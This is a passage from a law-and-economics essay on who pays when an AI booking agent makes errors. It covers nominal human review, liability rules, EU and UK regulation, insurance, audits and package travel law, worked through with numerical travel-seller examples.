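De Chiara and colleagues also work out when a deployer will pay for a review that doesn't affect its decision. They consider a low-risk action, one worth taking even without the AI's advice. If the AI recommends the action, the deployer takes it whatever the review shows. A bad result means only that the AI's information was unreliable, and the action is still worth taking without that information.

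As before, V is the deployer's gain from the action, and H and d are the harm to others and the deployer's reputational loss if it goes wrong. Let b be the deployer's belief that the action is safe, after seeing the AI's recommendation. Without a review, the deployer expects to earn:

V − (1 − b)(H + d)

A review costs k and exposes unreliable information with probability m. In the model, a recommended action goes wrong only when the information was unreliable, so m is also the chance that the review raised a warning before the harm. The deployer has to pay H only if there was a warning. With a review, it therefore expects to earn:

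V − (1 − b)(mH + d) − k

The review saves the deployer (1 − b)(1 − m)H in damages and costs k, so it pays for itself when:

H > k / [(1 − m)(1 − b)]

A lower catch rate makes this condition easier to meet, because a reviewer who notices less leaves fewer warnings on file, and each warning makes the deployer liable if the action goes wrong. The review prevents no harm, so everything spent on it is wasted.

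In the travel example, b is 99% and H is $400. The click saves 0.01 × 0.95 × $400, or $3.80, and costs $0.25, so the seller gains $3.55 per booking. The full check saves $1.60 and costs $1.50, so the seller gains $0.10. The click pays for itself when an error would cost more than about $26, compared with $375 for the full check.

These figures depend on the assumption that the seller proceeds whatever the check shows. That is strange for the July ticket, since a reviewer who notices the wrong month can correct it for free. The table compares the seller's expected cost per booking with and without this assumption.

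| Review of each booking | Strict liability | Conditional liability, seller corrects the errors it finds | Conditional liability, seller proceeds whatever the check shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Quick click | $4.05 | $0.25 | $0.45 |
| Full check | $3.10 | $1.50 | $3.90 |

The click is the seller's cheapest choice in both conditional columns. The last column fits vaguer requests better. If a traveller wrote "next Friday", a reviewer might suspect that the agent had guessed the date, but the booking would still probably be right, and the fare might rise while the seller asked the traveller. If the seller went ahead with the reviewer's doubt on file, it would be in a worse legal position than if the reviewer had noticed nothing, so it would have a reason to discourage reviewers from writing their doubts down.

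Deployers may also pay for a review and ignore it when the action is risky. In De Chiara and colleagues' numerical example, a deployer that pays for all the harm reviews the AI only when the AI's accuracy is between about 0.14 and 0.89. Under conditional liability, if a court can't verify what the review found, the deployer reviews at every accuracy up to about 0.95 but follows each favourable recommendation whatever the review finds. If the court can verify the result, the deployer heeds the review's warnings but still reviews too often, at every accuracy up to about 0.93.

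### How often courts have to reject the click

So far the courts have either accepted every approval or ignored them all. A real seller would be unsure which approvals a court would accept. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) shows that this kind of uncertainty can lead to too little care or too much.

In their model, a defendant chooses how risky its conduct will be without knowing where the court will draw the line. Let x be the riskiness of the conduct, L(x) the expected loss to others and F(x) the probability that a court finds the defendant liable. L′(x) and F′(x) show how fast these rise as x rises. If the conduct is already at its best level for society, a little more risk changes the defendant's expected profit by:

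[1 − F(x)]L′(x) − F′(x)L(x)

The first term is the part of the extra loss that the defendant expects to escape paying, which gives it a reason to take more risk. The second term comes from the higher chance of having to pay for the whole loss, which makes the defendant more cautious. The defendant takes too little care if the first term is larger and too much if the second is larger.

The seller's choice works in a similar way. Suppose that every traveller with a wrong ticket sues, that courts always accept the full check as a defence, and that they reject the click in a share r of cases. The click costs the seller $0.25 plus $3.80 × r, and the full check costs $1.50. The full check is cheaper once r is above 33%, so the seller can have reason to choose it even if courts sometimes accept the click.

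That share rises if courts make other mistakes or if the agent is more accurate.

| Circumstances | How often courts must reject the click before the seller prefers the full check |
|---|---|
| 1% error rate, courts always accept the full check | 33% |
| 1% error rate, courts reject the full check a fifth of the time | 41% |
| 1% error rate, courts can't tell the two apart and reject both equally often | 57% |
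| 0.5% error rate, courts always accept the full check | 66% |

In the third row, premise 2 is true but the conclusion can still be false. A court that can't tell a careful approval from a careless one might reject 60% of both. The seller would then choose the full check, because it leaves fewer errors for travellers to sue over. A court protects nominal review by accepting most approvals, and a court that can't judge their quality doesn't have to accept most of them.

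The problem is different in the last row, where the error rate is 0.5% and neither kind of review is worth its cost. If courts treat a seller that reviews nothing as careless, the seller will review anyway, and the total cost is lower with the click ($2.15) than with the full check ($2.30). Some approvals that look like evasion may therefore be the less wasteful way to meet the courts' demand for review, particularly where the agent is already very accurate.

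The amount of damages also matters, because a careless seller could argue that a full check would have missed 40% of the errors anyway, so its carelessness caused only $2.20 of the $3.80 loss. Calfee and Craswell call damages that cover only this extra loss incremental. Courts often award incremental damages when they know what would have happened with proper care, but sometimes award the full loss when they know only what would probably have happened. With incremental damages, the second term in Calfee and Craswell's formula disappears, and uncertainty leads only to too little care. For the seller, courts would have to reject the click 57% of the time instead of 33%.

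Courts can correct this by dividing incremental damages by the probability that they find the defendant liable. If they reject 40% of clicks, this multiplies the damages by 2.5, and a seller that uses the click again expects to pay $2.20 for its carelessness. Calfee and Craswell warn against using the same multiplier with full damages, which already push defendants towards extra care, so the right multiplier would be smaller and sometimes below one.

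A clearer legal standard seems a simpler remedy, but it helps only if the standard describes a good review. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a later legal article on uncertain standards, finds that less uncertainty tends to lead people to take more compliant positions. Even a vague duty to take reasonable care would be better than a clear rule that a named employee must approve each booking, because that rule would reduce r to zero and the seller would pay for a nominal approval, certain that it counted as care.

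### Legal definitions of a real review

Several laws already require more than a person's presence. *Article 14*, the AI Act's main rule on oversight, published online by the European Commission, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their developers must enable reviewers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

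The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer who isn't allowed to refuse a booking, or who has never learned the fare rules, would not qualify. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

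These rules describe the reviewer and the tools, but they don't set a catch rate. A well-trained employee with full authority can still click "approve" after a quick glance. Requiring two reviewers helps little if neither looks carefully, since two independent reviewers who each catch 5% of errors would together catch just under 10%. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act places the duty about automation bias on the developer and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In travel sales, the developer might put a warning on the screen, while the seller decides how many bookings each employee must approve in an hour.

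The two articles don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet safety rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Even then they probably won't cover an ordinary booking agent. Nannini and colleagues, in a table of common types of agent, list a customer service agent that processes refunds and changes orders as high-risk only if it becomes part of credit or insurance decisions. A court judging a travel seller might still treat the articles as a guide to good practice.

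EU data protection law applies more widely. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the exceptions covers decisions that are necessary for a contract, but even then the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

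If any human approval took a decision outside Article 22, a deployer could avoid the article with a click. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores and passes them to banks, argued that the banks made the lending decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that where a bank draws strongly on the score, calculating it is itself an automated decision. The Court reasoned that companies could otherwise get around Article 22 by treating the score as mere preparation for someone else's decision.

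The judgment weakens premise 2 because the Court relied on what happened after low scores, not only on the fact that a separate bank took the final step. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads it as covering cases where people take part but almost always follow the score. That may go somewhat too far. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the result rested on a factual finding about the banks, and the Court did not say how much review would have been enough.

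The same reasoning would also be hard to apply to bookings, because even a perfect reviewer agrees with an accurate agent almost every time. And Article 22 determines whether a business may automate a decision and what rights people then have, but not who pays for the July ticket.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. Some approvals plainly fall short of this standard, but courts and the regulator will have to work out which.

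California's privacy regulations define human involvement more specifically. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee who reads only the agent's summary would not meet this standard, because the traveller's own message is relevant information. The rules cover decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare, so they don't apply to travel bookings. Businesses that already use such technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

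None of these laws directly decides a negligence claim. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, proposes a similar standard for such claims, under which a deployer that merely puts a person in the loop has not taken reasonable care. Courts would consider whether the person had real influence or was only a "warm body", whether the deployer had designed the work to keep the reviewer alert, and whether it had trained reviewers on the system's failures. Htin also suggests making reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's, but the same step didn't improve physicians' accuracy in the heart-sound experiment, so a court shouldn't assume that it works.

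Part of Htin's proposal could also lead to another kind of nominal compliance. Under it, developers that follow a recognised standard for managing AI risk would have initial evidence of reasonable care. This would make a court's job easier, but a developer could then spend its money on the documents the standard requires instead of on a more accurate agent.

### What logs, review times and refusal rates reveal

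To apply any of these tests, a court needs evidence of how people reviewed the bookings. A log can show which screen an employee saw, when they opened it and what they clicked. This is enough to expose some nominal review. If the screen showed only the agent's summary, the reviewer could not have compared the booking with the traveller's request, however long the screen stayed open. The deployer must also still have the log when the dispute arises. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require deployers to keep logs for at least six months, according to INNOQ's *Article 26*, but a traveller who books a year ahead may discover the error after that.

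Review times also help show whether a check was done. If an employee costs $30 an hour, the full check takes three minutes and the click takes 30 seconds. Approving most bookings within 20 seconds therefore casts doubt on a seller's claim to do full checks. But short reviews aren't always poor ones. The people in Yan's experiment took about eight seconds per action and blocked almost 60% of the unrequested ones. A long review time doesn't prove much either, since an employee can open ten bookings at once and approve them all three minutes later.

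A refusal rate is even easier to fake, because a careless reviewer can match a perfect reviewer's rate by refusing 1% of bookings at random. If each mistaken refusal costs $10 to fix, this raises the cost of the click from $0.25 to $0.35 per booking, still far below the $1.50 for the full check.

Comparing the errors that reviewers stop with the errors that travellers report would be more informative. Suppose the seller makes 20,000 bookings and its agent gets 200 of them wrong. With the full check, reviewers stop 120 errors and 80 reach travellers. With the click, they stop 10 and 190 reach travellers. If only half of those travellers complain, the full check appears to catch 75% of errors and the click about 10%. Both figures are too high, but a court could still easily tell the two checks apart. Random refusals don't improve the seller's figure, because the bookings they stop contain no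 errors.

The seller can distort this comparison because it counts the errors itself. If it records most complaints as customers' own mistakes and counts only one in 20 of the agent's errors, the click appears to catch about half of all errors. Planted test errors are a more direct measure, but a seller can choose easy ones. Both measures would be more reliable if someone outside the company classified a sample of the complaints and chose the test errors.

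The cost of such evidence limits its use in court. A traveller who has lost $400 won't pay an expert to analyse 20,000 bookings, so the court hearing her claim will probably see only the log entry for her ticket. De Chiara and colleagues similarly say that conditional liability may be impossible to apply or may involve unreasonably high litigation costs. A regulator, or a company that buys thousands of trips a year, is better placed to demand the full record.

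Courts may also judge the review by its result. Htin warns of hindsight bias, in which a court concludes that a precaution must have been missing because an accident happened. In the July ticket case, anyone who sees "12 June" beside "12 July" in court will think the error was obvious. Hindsight bias therefore makes a recorded approval a weaker defence than premise 2 suggests. But it is also unfair to a seller that did the full check and still missed the error, as happens with 40% of errors, and it moves the rule closer to strict liability without anyone having decided to change it.

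### Whether the shallow check is really cheaper

Premise 3 is true of wages, since the click saves $1.25 of an employee's time. But with the click, 0.95% of bookings reach the traveller with an error, compared with 0.4% with the full check, and some of the affected travellers will take their business elsewhere. If each of those errors cost the seller more than about $227 in lost business, the seller would choose the full check even where the click was a complete defence. A company with regular corporate clients could easily lose that much, though a website whose customers book once a year and rarely read about its mistakes might not.

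Better tools also make the click less attractive. If software showed the request and the booking side by side and cut the cost of a full check to $0.75, courts would need to reject the click only 13% of the time, rather than 33%, for the seller to prefer the full check. Lawmakers worried about nominal review may therefore do about as well by making real review cheaper as by making courts more suspicious.

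The argument also assumes that the deployer chooses the shallow check. But a deployer may pay for a full check and get only a click of approval, because reviewers become less careful over a long session, as they did in Anthropic's test. Under strict liability, the deployer would want to discover this decline because it pays for the extra errors. If any recorded approval protects the deployer from liability, it has no such reason to investigate, and an investigation might produce evidence against it.

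### The reviewer as a moral crumple zone

An approval also identifies someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over the automated system involved. Elish compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

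One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no instrument that directly showed the water level, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the plant's filters. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

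Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to Htin, the car's software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show instead of watching the road. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver bore some blame, but few people stay alert when they spend long hours watching a system that rarely requires intervention.

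These are a few well-known accidents, so they don't show how often reviewers take the blame, but they suggest why a company might keep nominal review even where it is useless in court. Under strict liability, the click costs the seller $0.05 more per booking than it saves. That is a small price if it lets the seller tell the press that an employee broke company policy by approving the ticket, even if the employee had 30 seconds, a poor screen and an hourly quota.

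A seller that blames an employee generally still has to pay, because employers are usually liable for their employees' carelessness at work. But if the traveller was the reviewer and clicked "confirm" on a screen that said 12 July, the seller can argue that the mistake was partly or wholly hers, and she may have to bear the loss. In most American states, the rule that would let her reverse the purchase doesn't apply if the seller gave her a chance to review and correct it.

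The traveller's own confirmation is the cheapest nominal review for the seller, which doesn't pay for her time. A traveller who reads the screen may catch a quarter of the errors, five times as many as the employee who clicks to approve. But if her confirmation is a complete defence whether or not she read the screen, the seller gains no legal protection by showing the date in large type.

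## When the deployer expects to pay less than the loss

Under strict liability, a travel seller owes the traveller for every wrong ticket, whatever its approval records show. But the seller may pay less than it owes, because some travellers never claim, a small seller may run out of money, and an insurer may pay instead. The seller may also pay less if it avoids looking for errors that its customers haven't noticed. Any of these can lead it to drop a check that would prevent more loss than it costs.

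### Losses that travellers don't claim

Suppose the seller compensates only a share c of the loss from its agent's errors. At a 1% error rate, the full check prevents $2.40 of loss per booking but saves the seller only $2.40 × c. The check costs $1.50, so it saves the seller money only if c is above 62.5%. If c is 50%, the seller expects to pay $2.00 per booking with no review and $2.30 with the full check, including the cost of the check. Dropping the check saves the seller $0.30 per booking but adds $1.20 to travellers' uncompensated losses.

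The threshold for c is lower where errors are more common. For the risky bookings, 3% of which go wrong, the full check pays for itself once c exceeds 21%. At an error rate of 0.75%, c has to exceed 83%. When losses go unclaimed, deployers therefore drop the least valuable checks first.

Whether the seller keeps the full check depends on the share of the total loss that travellers recover, not on the share of travellers who claim. In the earlier case, 98% of errors cost $200 and 2% cost $10,200. If everyone with a large loss claims but only a quarter of the others do, fewer than 27% of the affected travellers claim, yet the seller pays 63% of the total loss, which is just enough to make the full check worthwhile. If only those with large losses claim, the seller pays 51% and drops the check.

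It is uncertain how many travellers would claim for an agent's error. Some won't notice it, especially if the agent only forgot a loyalty benefit or got a tax wrong, and others will decide that $60 isn't worth the time it takes to claim. Lawsuits are a poor guide because few people sue over a wasted fare. A Gallagher study cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) found that AI-related lawsuits rose 137% from 2024 to 2025, but the categories it highlights are patents, copyright and personal injuries such as privacy violations.

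Card chargebacks make claiming easier, because the traveller can ask her bank to reverse the payment without hiring a lawyer. But a chargeback returns at most what she paid. In the Rome example the fare is a third of her loss, so even if every such traveller got the fare back, c would be 33% and the seller would still drop the check. The bank also reverses the payment against the merchant of record, the business named on the card statement. If that is the airline, the seller pays nothing unless the airline can pass the cost on to it.

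A class action can recover small losses for thousands of people at once. It works better for a fault that affects everyone in the same way, such as an update that swaps day and month, than for scattered misreadings of "next Friday". The lawyers' share of the settlement doesn't affect the seller's incentives, because the seller pays the same total. In the United States, contract terms that require individual arbitration can often block class actions.

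An automatic refund does the most to make the deployer bear the loss, because the traveller doesn't have to do anything. It works for errors that software can recognise, such as a duplicate booking. But software that can recognise a duplicate can usually stop the agent from paying for it, and an automatic refund would miss the errors that need a human to spot them.

### Damages above the loss

Courts could make up for unclaimed losses by raising the damages on the claims they hear. The usual formula divides the harm by the probability that the injurer has to pay. If half of the affected travellers recover, damages for a $400 loss would be $800. The seller would then expect to pay the full $4.00 per booking without review and $3.10 with the full check, so it would choose the full check. These damages serve a different purpose from the higher damages meant to limit an agent's autonomy, because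 they only make the seller's total payments match the harm.

The multiplier is hard to set, partly because larger awards attract more claims. If damages of $800 persuade 80% of travellers to claim instead of 50%, the seller expects to pay $6.40 per unreviewed booking. The full check then saves the seller money when the error rate is above 0.39%, although the check is worth its cost only above 0.625%.

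American courts can already award punitive damages on top of compensation. Ramakrishnan warns against abolishing them because compensation alone can leave companies with far too little reason to take care. But courts reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, including reckless indifference to other people's rights. Booking the wrong month would rarely qualify, so multiplying damages for ordinary booking errors would probably require a statute.

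### A seller that can't pay

A company can't lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) considers injurers who can't pay the full damages they owe. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Such injurers weigh the cost of care against the probability of an accident multiplied by their assets, instead of by the full loss. Under strict liability, they therefore take too little care, or none if their assets are low enough, and engage in too much of the risky activity.

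A travel seller can cover a steady flow of $400 errors from its income, but a single fault that spoils thousands of bookings is a greater danger. Suppose a seller makes 1,000 bookings a day through an agent whose error rate has fallen to 0.5%, so it has rightly stopped checking every booking. Each year there is a 10% chance that a software update makes a fifth of the bookings wrong. If nobody checks any bookings, the fault lasts 14 days and causes 2,800 errors, which cost $1.12 million. An employee who fully checked a sample of 30 bookings a day would almost certainly notice the fault on the first day, after 200 errors and $80,000 of loss. Checking the sample costs about $16,400 a year and reduces the expected annual loss by $104,000.

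The table shows what a rich seller and a poor seller expect to pay each year for the daily sample and the faulty update. The figures for negligence apply if a court accepts the sample as reasonable care.

| Seller's assets | Liability rule | No sample | Daily sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Strict liability | $112,000 | $24,400 |
| $2 million | Negligence | $112,000 | $16,400 |
| $200,000 | Strict liability | $20,000 | $24,400 |
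| $200,000 | Negligence | $20,000 | $16,400 |

The poor seller pays for the sample under negligence but skips it under strict liability, because taking care removes its liability entirely under negligence and only reduces it under strict liability. Shavell reaches the same conclusion in general terms. Ramakrishnan applies it to AI developers that could not pay for the worst disasters their models might cause, and adds that under negligence a company's lawyers can tell its managers that better testing offers some protection from ruin.

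Shavell assumes that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite ranking when care costs money, as wages do, with strict liability producing more care. One reason may be that when a seller goes bankrupt, part of the money it paid reviewers would otherwise have gone to its customers, so review costs the owners less than the full wages. This doesn't affect the example, because a seller that takes the sample can pay the $80,000. It could matter if the fault would bankrupt the seller with or without the sample.

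Sellers with few assets also have a reason to grow. At 1,000 bookings a day without the sample, the faulty update adds an expected loss of $0.31 per booking, but a seller with $200,000 expects to pay only about $0.05 of it. If the seller doubles its bookings, the possible harm doubles to $2.24 million but the most it can lose is still $200,000, so it expects to pay less than $0.03 per booking. Van't Veld (1997), in *The Judgement Proof Opportunity*, expects that firms without enough wealth to cover the harm they cause will choose the wrong scale of operation as well as the wrong level of care.

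A large travel company might try to pay less than the loss by hiring a nearly insolvent contractor to run the agent. *Liability and organizational choice* explains that this can backfire because the contractor takes too little care, which leads to more accidents, and the extra liability may cost the company more than the arrangement saves. That would be likely in travel if customers could still claim against the company whose name was on the website.

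Shavell considers several remedies. Lawmakers could require a minimum level of assets, but this would shut out some sellers that could easily afford the expected loss. A seller that takes the daily sample causes an expected loss of only $8,000 a year from the faulty update, but might never have $1.12 million. A regulator could instead require the sample by law, which would correct the level of care but not the number of bookings. Lawmakers could also make sellers buy liability insurance. The insolvency protection in package travel law has the related aim of protecting travellers when the company they booked with fails.

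### Audits that create evidence against the seller

Another drawback for the seller is that the daily sample may reveal errors the affected travellers haven't noticed. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identified this problem for companies whose employees break the law, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, developed the argument. Monitoring reduces what the company expects to pay by deterring some wrongdoing, but increases it by making the authorities more likely to find out about the wrongdoing that still happens.

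In one example, five employees break the law if the company doesn't monitor them, and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each offence. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. If F is the fine for each offence, the company expects to pay F without monitoring and 1.5F with it, plus the cost of monitoring. No fine would make monitoring worthwhile, and a larger fine makes it even less attractive.

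To illustrate the problem, Arlen and Kraakman describe a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls to prevent fraud. They note that the American government used such records against the trading firm Princeton Newport, including tapes of its traders' calls.

An audit of an AI agent's logs can reduce errors by showing the seller what to fix, even though fear of punishment doesn't make the agent behave better. Suppose, with the same proportions, that an audit costs $50,000 a year and reduces the agent's errors from 1,000 to 600. It also raises the share of affected travellers who recover their losses from a fifth to half, because the seller's files now identify the errors and a claimant's lawyer can demand to see them.

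| Yearly result | No audit | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers' losses | $400,000 | $240,000 |
| Damages at $400 per successful claim | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| Seller's total cost, including the audit | $80,000 | $170,000 |
| Travellers' losses plus the audit | $400,000 | $290,000 |

The audit saves $110,000 overall, but the seller would lose $90,000 by paying for it. This conflict would shrink if more travellers already recovered their losses. If more than 60% would recover without the audit, an audit that prevents 40% of errors reduces the damages even if every traveller still affected recovers with it.

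A reviewer who stops the July ticket before it is booked prevents the loss and leaves the seller with nothing to pay, so review before a booking doesn't cause the same difficulty. According to Arlen and Kraakman, strict liability generally works well for measures that only prevent wrongdoing, but badly for measures that make detection more likely. A strictly liable seller may therefore be willing to check bookings in advance but reluctant to study its old ones, even though doing so could reveal that its agent keeps making the same mistake.

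The seller may also keep fewer logs. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability can make this problem worse than negligence does, because under negligence a company that chooses the riskier course is more likely to be found careless. Arlen and Kraakman also prefer a duty to monitor, since a company that fulfils it doesn't have to pay for the offences it uncovers. But such a duty, like negligence, leaves the activity level too high.

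Their remedy combines the two rules. Every company pays for its employees' wrongdoing, but one that monitors, investigates and reports pays a lower penalty, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. The seller that audits would pay $800 for each of the 300 successful claims against it, or $240,000, which equals its travellers' total losses. The audit brings its costs to $290,000. A seller that doesn't audit faces only 200 successful claims, so auditing is cheaper only if the damages on each of those claims exceed $1,450.

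Arlen and Kraakman write mainly about penalties for deliberate wrongdoing. They warn that in private claims, generous damages can also make victims careless or encourage frivolous suits. A court would also have to decide what counts as an audit, and a seller could respond by doing a shallow one.

American lawmakers have tried simpler versions of this idea. Federal sentencing guidelines from 1991 reduce a company's penalty if it has carried out certain compliance duties, and by the end of 1996 at least 18 states gave some legal privilege to companies' environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman think neither approach gives companies the right incentives. A privilege for audits of agent logs would make the seller less afraid to audit them, but it could also keep the evidence from the traveller who needs it. AIUC, a company that insures and audits AI agents, proposes that financial firms share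 information about AI incidents, with safeguards for legal privilege. The incidents would be classified by cause, including failures of human oversight.

### How insurance changes the incentive to check

An insurer can pay $1.12 million when the seller can't. But a seller with full cover at a fixed premium saves nothing by preventing errors, so it drops the $1.50 check. Shavell shows that the outcome depends on whether the insurer can observe how much care the policyholder takes. An insurer that can observe this could charge $4.00 per booking to a seller that doesn't review and $1.60 to one that does the full check. Checking would then save the seller $2.40 in premium, as much as it would save in expected losses without insurance.

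An insurer that can't observe whether the seller reviews bookings can make the seller bear part of each loss. As with unclaimed losses, review is worthwhile for the seller only if it bears more than 62.5% of the loss, which for a $400 error means a deductible above $250. If the deductible for each error were much larger, the seller would pay for ordinary booking mistakes in full. The insurance would then mostly affect how carefully the seller guards against a fault that spoils thousands of bookings, if the policy treats those losses as one claim.

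The insurer can also make review a condition of cover, for instance by refusing to pay for non-refundable bookings over $1,000 that no employee approved. But, like a court, it would struggle to tell whether the employee had checked a booking carefully or just clicked "approve". Shavell notes that insurers can verify safety devices more easily than behaviour. The insurer could probably confirm that the seller had installed software to compare dates, or that it had sampled 30 bookings a day, but not that its reviewers stayed alert.

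The sellers whose customers most need this cover have the least reason to buy it. For the seller with $200,000, about 82% of the premium for $1.12 million of cover would pay for losses that its travellers would otherwise bear. With the daily sample, a fair premium would be $8,000 a year, bringing the seller's total cost to $24,400, compared with $20,000 if it had neither the insurance nor the sample. If the law required insurance and the insurer could verify the sample, the seller would take the sample, because the premium without it would be $112,000. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory cover tends to weaken care when insurers can't observe that care.

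### What insurers cover and exclude

Premiums probably give sellers little reason to review bookings at present. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the risk from AI agents as largely unpriced in existing policies, many of which don't mention AI. A travel seller would normally rely on errors and omissions insurance. According to Progressive Commercial, this insurance can cover booking mistakes, and accredited ticket sellers often need it. If such a policy doesn't mention AI, it may cover the agent's errors at a price that doesn't depend on whether anyone reviews the bookings.

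Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from coverage. The best-known exclusions are three standard clauses that Verisk, whose ISO forms American insurers use in their policies, has offered since January 2026. They let an insurer exclude bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The definition covers any model trained on data that can create content or responses, so it would include most booking agents. But the traveller with the July ticket has suffered only a financial loss, which these general liability policies don't usually cover anyway. In July 2026 a Verisk executive who helped write the clauses told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them.

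An exclusion from the insurer Berkley matters more for booking errors because it is written for errors and omissions policies, among others. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI and to the policyholder's own AI policies and procedures. The wording is so broad that having an employee approve each booking probably wouldn't restore the cover. A seller with such a policy would be insured if an employee booked the wrong month but not if its agent did, so it would have a reason to check the agent's work or have employees make more of the bookings. If the seller has few assets, however, the exclusion mainly leaves its customers with no one who can compensate them.

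Insurance exclusions can also make higher damages less effective. ISO has proposed a separate clause, effective from January 2026, that excludes "multiple, exemplary or punitive damages" from general liability policies, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). If errors and omissions insurers used similar wording, a seller that owed $800 for a $400 loss might have to pay at least the extra $400 itself. A solvent seller would then have more reason to check, but a poor one would go bankrupt sooner.

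Other companies sell insurance designed for AI. Armilla offers a policy that pays when an AI system fails to perform as intended, and FF News reports that the updated version includes third parties' financial losses from an AI model's errors. Big I describes a Testudo policy for businesses that use AI systems bought from a vendor. This policy also covers customers' financial losses, and Testudo promises buyers that they won't face long audits. That makes the policy easier to sell but leaves Testudo with less information about how carefully each business reviews its AI's work. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC instead combines insurance with audits against its own safety standard for agents.

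Published advice to buyers focuses on documents and procedures. A list of controls in IT Brew (2025) begins with human-in-the-loop oversight, and Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* tells companies to document who is responsible for AI before they renew their policies. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* suggests that insurers ask for evidence of such arrangements, much as cyber insurers set minimum requirements. A seller could satisfy these requests with nominal review. An insurer would learn much more from the results of planted test errors, because they measure the catch rate on which the premium should depend.

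Insurers may not insist on human review. Phil Dawson of Armilla told TPI Media Group that the point of advanced AI is largely to replace human help and oversight. If software prevents the same losses more cheaply than a human check, an insurer has no reason to prefer the human check and may offer a lower premium to deployers that use the software instead.

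## Package travel law in the EU and the UK: liability for booking errors

In the EU and the UK, a company that sells a package holiday has to pay for most errors in the booking, however careful it was. The rules predate AI agents and make no exception for bookings made by software. They come close to the strict liability that, in theory, gives a travel seller a reason to do the full check. But they cover only packages, so they don't help the traveller with the July ticket, who bought only a flight.

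### Packages and their organisers

The EU's Package Travel Directive (2015/2302) defines a package as a combination of at least two different types of travel service for the same trip. The types are passenger transport, accommodation, vehicle hire and other tourist services, such as guided tours. The UK government's guide for businesses, *The package Travel and Linked Arrangements Regulations 2018* (2022), describes six ways of creating a package. In one, a traveller puts a flight and a hotel in the same basket on a website and then pays, even if each has a separate contract. A hotel room sold with Disneyland tickets is also a package. Small extras don't count, so adding fish and chips on the third evening to a room in a pub doesn't create one.

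A traveller who asks an AI agent for a flight and a hotel in Rome, and approves both together, has bought a package. Article 13 of the Package Travel Directive makes one trader, the organiser, responsible for every service in the package, including those that airlines and hotels provide. Morandi and Tincani, in *Collective Commentary about the New Package Travel Directive*, explain that the organiser has to secure everything the traveller was promised. The UK guide gives practical reasons for this. A problem with one service can spoil the others, and the traveller may have no contract with the hotel or may not speak the language used there. She has also usually paid a large sum long in advance.

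If a service doesn't match the contract, the organiser must put it right, unless that is impossible or disproportionately expensive. If the problem isn't put right, the traveller can claim a price reduction and compensation. To avoid paying compensation, the organiser must prove that the problem was attributable to the traveller, to an unconnected third party whose actions were unforeseeable or unavoidable, or to unavoidable and extraordinary circumstances, so having checked the booking carefully is not a defence. The contract may limit compensation to three times the package price, except for personal injury and for harm that the organiser caused intentionally or negligently. A traveller who loses three times her fare, as in the Rome example, would still recover her full loss.

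Article 13, however, covers only differences between the trip and the contract. If the traveller asked for 12 June and the agent wrote 12 July into the contract, a July trip matches the contract. She must rely instead on Article 21, which covers errors in the booking itself.

### Article 21 and its exceptions

Article 21 of the directive makes a trader liable for two kinds of error. The first is an error caused by a technical defect in the booking system that is attributable to the trader. Prager, in the same *Collective Commentary*, gives the example of a family that asks for interconnecting rooms, but a software fault stops the request from reaching the hotel. If the fault is in the seller's system rather than the hotel's, the seller is liable and may have to pay for two rooms elsewhere.

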